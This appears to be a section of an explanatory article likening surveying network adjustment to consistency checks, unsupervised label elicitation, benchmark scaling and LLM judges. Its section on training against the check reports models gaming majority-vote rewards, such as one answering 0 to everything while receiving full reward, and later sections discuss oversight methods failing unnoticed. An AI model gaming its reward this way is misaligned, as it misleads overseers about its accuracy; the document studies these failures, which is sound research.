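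Each connected group needs its own verified answer, since knowing that N is odd does not help check claims about an unrelated number. With 20 separate groups and no verified answers, about a million combinations of answers (2²⁰) satisfy every relation.

If the verified answer is wrong, every answer in its group is reversed and all the relations still hold, just as a single wrong anchor shifts every height in a levelling network. If 100 answers depend on one human check that is right 95 per cent of the time, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 are wrong. Taking the majority of three independent checks in the group lowers that chance to 0.7 per cent, and any disagreement between the checks means that at least one is wrong.

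Other relations can rule out the reversed answers. Suppose P implies Q, P is false and Q is true. Flipping both makes P true and Q false, which violates the implication. But a solver can still satisfy the rule that at most one rival answer is correct by calling them all false.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2022, has this ambiguity. It looks for a direction in a language model's internal activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, but nothing in the method determines which end means "true". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested CCS and reported the better of the two directions for each dataset, a choice that requires some correct answers.

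### Contradictions in chess and forecasting

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used exact relations between answers to find errors where people could not grade each answer. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, which rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board should not change its rating. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent.

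Letting the program search eight times as far reduced its failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random cases can be misleading.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models for forecasts, using 380 questions in 1,220 variants. The table gives the share of cases where the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages do not describe current systems.

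| Relation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady change over time, as in sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a third test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. When answers conflict like this, at least one must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Fluri and colleagues add that a model can pass every check and still be wrong.

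In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined whether consistency predicts accuracy. They tested forecasters built from eight language models against ten rules of probability, and measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a set of forecasts. Like chi-squared, this profit is zero if the forecasts fit the rules exactly and grows with the misfit.

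Paleka and colleagues compared consistency violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Violations of the conditional probability rule had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may help explain the difference. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate.

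They also tried a kind of adjustment, in which they put several related questions to GPT-4o mini and replaced its forecasts with the consistent set that a trader would bet on. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and did not become reliably more accurate. An adjustment reduces errors that differ from one forecast to the next, but if a model's estimate of the event itself is wrong, its answers to related questions are likely to be wrong in a matching way.

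### Labels from coherence

Wen and colleagues went further and used coherence to produce training labels without any verified answers. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels statements as true or false and looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

U = α × (sum of log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

Each log-probability measures how likely one label is under a pretrained language model, given all the other labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. ICM starts with random labels for about eight examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the most likely label under the model, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

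The table shows the accuracy of models after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

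The reference labels are the correct ones, except in the third row, where they come from individual human annotators. People were right on only 60 per cent of the blog posts.

The pretrained model keeps ICM's answers from coming out reversed because it already rates some statements as more likely to be true than others. For example, it rates "honesty is more harmless than lying" as more plausible than the opposite. ICM can change its starting labels later, so they are not anchors in the surveying sense, and accuracy fell only moderately even when all eight were wrong. Without the term for contradictions, ICM almost always gave every response pair in the third task the same label.

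Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, so the whole process is semi-supervised even if the last step uses no labels. In their theory, coherence improves accuracy when the model's initial expectations approximate well how the correct answers arise. Wen and colleagues constructed a case that doesn't meet this condition. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

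In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on the same datasets. Prompts with randomly labelled examples closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. The team also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the response comparisons, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent before it had labelled 256 examples.

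They found a leak in the misconceptions task as well. The consistency rule contained information from the answer key, because it required two responses to a question to get the same label whenever their true labels were the same. For one question, about the biggest European city that does not host a national government, every response was false. Under the rule, the method had to label them all true or all false, so recognising one obvious mistake was enough to label the whole group correctly.

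A coherent set of labels can also describe the wrong property. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added to maths problems a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation instead usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When they asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Similarly, levelling with wrongly scaled staffs can close every loop and still give wrong heights.

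### Benchmarks and judges on one scale

The closest match to a surveying adjustment is a comparison of AI benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A least-squares fit with a small extra penalty gave all the values.

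The scores do not determine the zero point or the scale of the capabilities and difficulties. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does dividing them all by a constant and multiplying every α by that constant. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. These two choices are a minimal constraint, so they cannot conflict with any score.

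The statistical model has 255 values, two of which Ho and colleagues fixed, so the redundancy is 1,071. They left out AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because benchmarks can be compared only if enough of the same models have taken them. The difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks is still poorly determined. Few AI models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates how difficult they are.

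Some of the misfits come from the assumption that one number describes a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, where Gemini models did better than predicted. Removing these scores as blunders would hide a real difference, just as removing one of the Indian latitudes would have hidden the tilt of the vertical. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. The adjustment would then treat correlated scores as independent.

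Researchers can rank individual answers in a similar way by asking a language model to judge them in pairs. HodgeRank then turns the judgements into scores by least squares. The version in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) can weight each pair by its number of comparisons. In *Voting with the Graph* (2025), a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the scores must add up to zero, as in a free network.

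A win, however, shows only which answer the judge prefers, not by how much, so even a consistent ranking can have a misclosure. If a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, and each win counts as a difference of 1, the misclosure is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Least squares gives the three answers scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3. If the judge prefers Z to X instead, the misclosure is 3 and all three scores are zero. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), studies consistently find that such circular preferences are common and that weaker judges have more of them.

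Comparing every model with a single reference requires fewer judgments but leaves no loops. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines this design with 22 models and 750 prompts. A judge makes 16,500 comparisons with one reference model, or 173,250 to compare every pair. As the title suggests, the best reference is a mediocre model. A very strong one would beat nearly every other model, so its wins would not distinguish them from each other.

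### Errors that models share

For an adjustment to work, the errors must be at least partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models often give the same answer even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. One pair from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Models may share mistakes because they learned from similar text.

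*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, but giving equal votes to models of unequal quality may also have contributed.

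Unanimous answers can be wrong too, especially on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes tests with eight candidate answers to each medical question. On three standard question sets, all eight agreed 55 to 59 per cent of the time, and 13 to 22 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, all eight agreed 29 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of those answers were wrong.

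Outside evidence helped separate wrong unanimous answers from correct ones. When the researchers retrieved counter-evidence and asked again, 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the correct ones. Telling the model to argue against its answer without new evidence changed none of 746 answers, much as measuring a line again with the same faulty bar leaves the error in place.

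Correlation limits the value of extra votes, just as it does for repeated measurements. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows this with the same formula. With an average correlation of 0.2, ten votes carry as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and no number of votes can carry more than five independent ones would.

Treating correlated votes from AI judges as independent can change a conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that in up to 28 per cent of comparisons between two AI systems, a test that counted each vote separately found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for the correlation did not. Using judges from different companies barely helped, because their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. A mix of the most advanced models and models with downloadable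 weights gave the most independent information.

The size of the errors is also uncertain, because a model's average error rate is a poor guide to its error rate on a particular question. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong. If each vote had an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 votes would be right about 98 per cent of the time, but this model's majority is wrong on 40 questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) tested this assumption on difficult science questions. In three of four cases, a single average error rate predicted wrong majorities at most 0.6 per cent of the time, but the observed rates were 42 to 60 per cent.

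A model's own confidence is not a safe substitute for verified answers. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. None of the methods that lacked correct labels for the task produced much higher confidence on the maths than on the opinions.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between different models can select correct answers better than process reward models, which grade each step of an argument. But according to its analysis, this depends on how uncorrelated the models' errors are, so the models have to be tested on questions with known answers before anyone relies on their agreement.

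Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it proves that someone is wrong. Suppose two judges each mark 100 answers right or wrong and disagree on 30. At least 30 of their judgements are mistaken, so they cannot both be more than 85 per cent accurate. If they agree on all 100, their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Corrada-Emmanuel develops this asymmetry into a general method in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025). In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), he uses the method to build an alarm that goes off only if at least one judge falls below a required standard. The alarm needs no answer key, but it can miss judges who make the same mistakes.

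### Wrong relations and answers without checks

Even when a rule is logically certain, a given pair of questions may not fit it. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to write paraphrases and removed the bad ones by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some. Paleka and colleagues generated related questions with GPT-4o and used a language model to check, for instance, that one question was the negation of another. If two questions have slightly different resolution dates, sound forecasts for them can break the rule.

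A second reader, or a model with different weaknesses, can check the relations that cause the largest misfits. In the four-claim example, wrongly recording "N² is odd" as the opposite of "N is odd" would make a correct set of answers look contradictory.

Shrivastava and colleagues point out that a system in use may have only one candidate answer to a question, so there is nothing to check it against and its redundancy number is zero.

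A single relation is also a weak check. In the negation rule, each forecast has a redundancy number of 1/2. Suppose random variation gives each a standard uncertainty of 0.05. By the surveyors' formula for the smallest detectable error, one forecast would have to be wrong by 0.29 before a strict test could be expected to detect it. If the model overestimates the probability of the event by 0.3 and underestimates that of its opposite by 0.3, no test of the sum of the two forecasts can detect the errors. Relations to other events can help, but only if the model's forecasts of those events don't contain the same mistake.

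### Training against the check

If training rewards consistency, an AI model can change its answers to make them agree, so a consistency check that was informative before training may stop being informative afterwards. Levelling does not have this problem with the terrain, since a hill's height does not depend on whether the loop closes. But the Dutch triangles that closed too well raise the suspicion that an observer who knew what the angles should sum to made the readings fit.

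Even prompting can improve consistency only on the rule it targets. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

Training has a stronger effect. In one common method, a model answers each question several times and is rewarded for the answers that match the majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that prolonged training with this method can suddenly raise the reward while accuracy on separate test questions collapses. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster than in training with correct labels, but without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

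*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of training on science questions, a small model gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. In a problem about preparing a sugar solution, its working contained the correct mass, 68.4 g, but its final answer was still 0. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

Researchers have tried to prevent this by rewarding variety as well. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a bonus for rare answers can stop a model from settling on the answer it gave most often at first, depending on where the bonus enters the calculation. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, a fixed bonus works if it is added to the reward before a division step but not after. However, getting a model to keep producing several answers does not show which one is correct.

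*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) defends majority rewards on the grounds that each training update combines many questions, so the update can point in roughly the right direction even when individual votes are wrong. The argument depends on whether the errors in a batch have a shared component, which is the surveyors' distinction between random and systematic errors.

### Adding a few verified answers

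A small set of correct labels can keep training on unlabelled questions from going wrong. In *TraPO* (2025), the model gets a reward for correct answers on labelled questions and for consistent answers on the rest. The paper calls the labelled examples an anchor and reports results close to full supervision with 10 per cent of the labels.

*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the labelled questions to learn how a model's correct and incorrect attempts differ, then uses that difference to judge how far to trust its rewards on unlabelled questions. With 10 per cent of the labels, the method did better than full supervision, and it beat the strongest competing methods by 4.1 per cent. The verified answers serve as fixed points and also help to set the weights of the unverified answers.

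*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) treats the choice of which answers to verify as a problem of finding the most valuable questions to label within a fixed budget, much as a surveyor chooses where to place anchors. Questions that a model consistently gets wrong would be especially valuable, but agreement among its answers is not enough to identify them.

Verified answers also have to stay fixed. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) analyses a group of agents that receive a few perfect corrections and then go back to following the majority. With 16 agents and nine corrections made at random, the risk of ending in a wrong consensus was still 48 per cent. A surveyor who let a majority of measurements override a verified height would have the same problem.

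The most difficult assumption to satisfy may be that the verified answers represent the hard cases. People can most easily verify answers to easy questions, and a method that works on those may fail on others. Canavan and colleagues trained a detector of true statements on labelled comparisons of two numbers, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the detector ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 per cent of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so 67 per cent of the time, although a method trained on a balanced set of unlabelled commands reached 75 per cent.

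Canavan and colleagues tried combining the easy labels, which could rule out irrelevant properties, with a consistency rule, which could adapt the detector to the harder task. This helped only partially, which they could measure because they had correct labels for the hard task. Someone using the method to look for harmful behaviour that people cannot recognise would have no such labels, and Canavan and colleagues warn that it could fail without anyone noticing.
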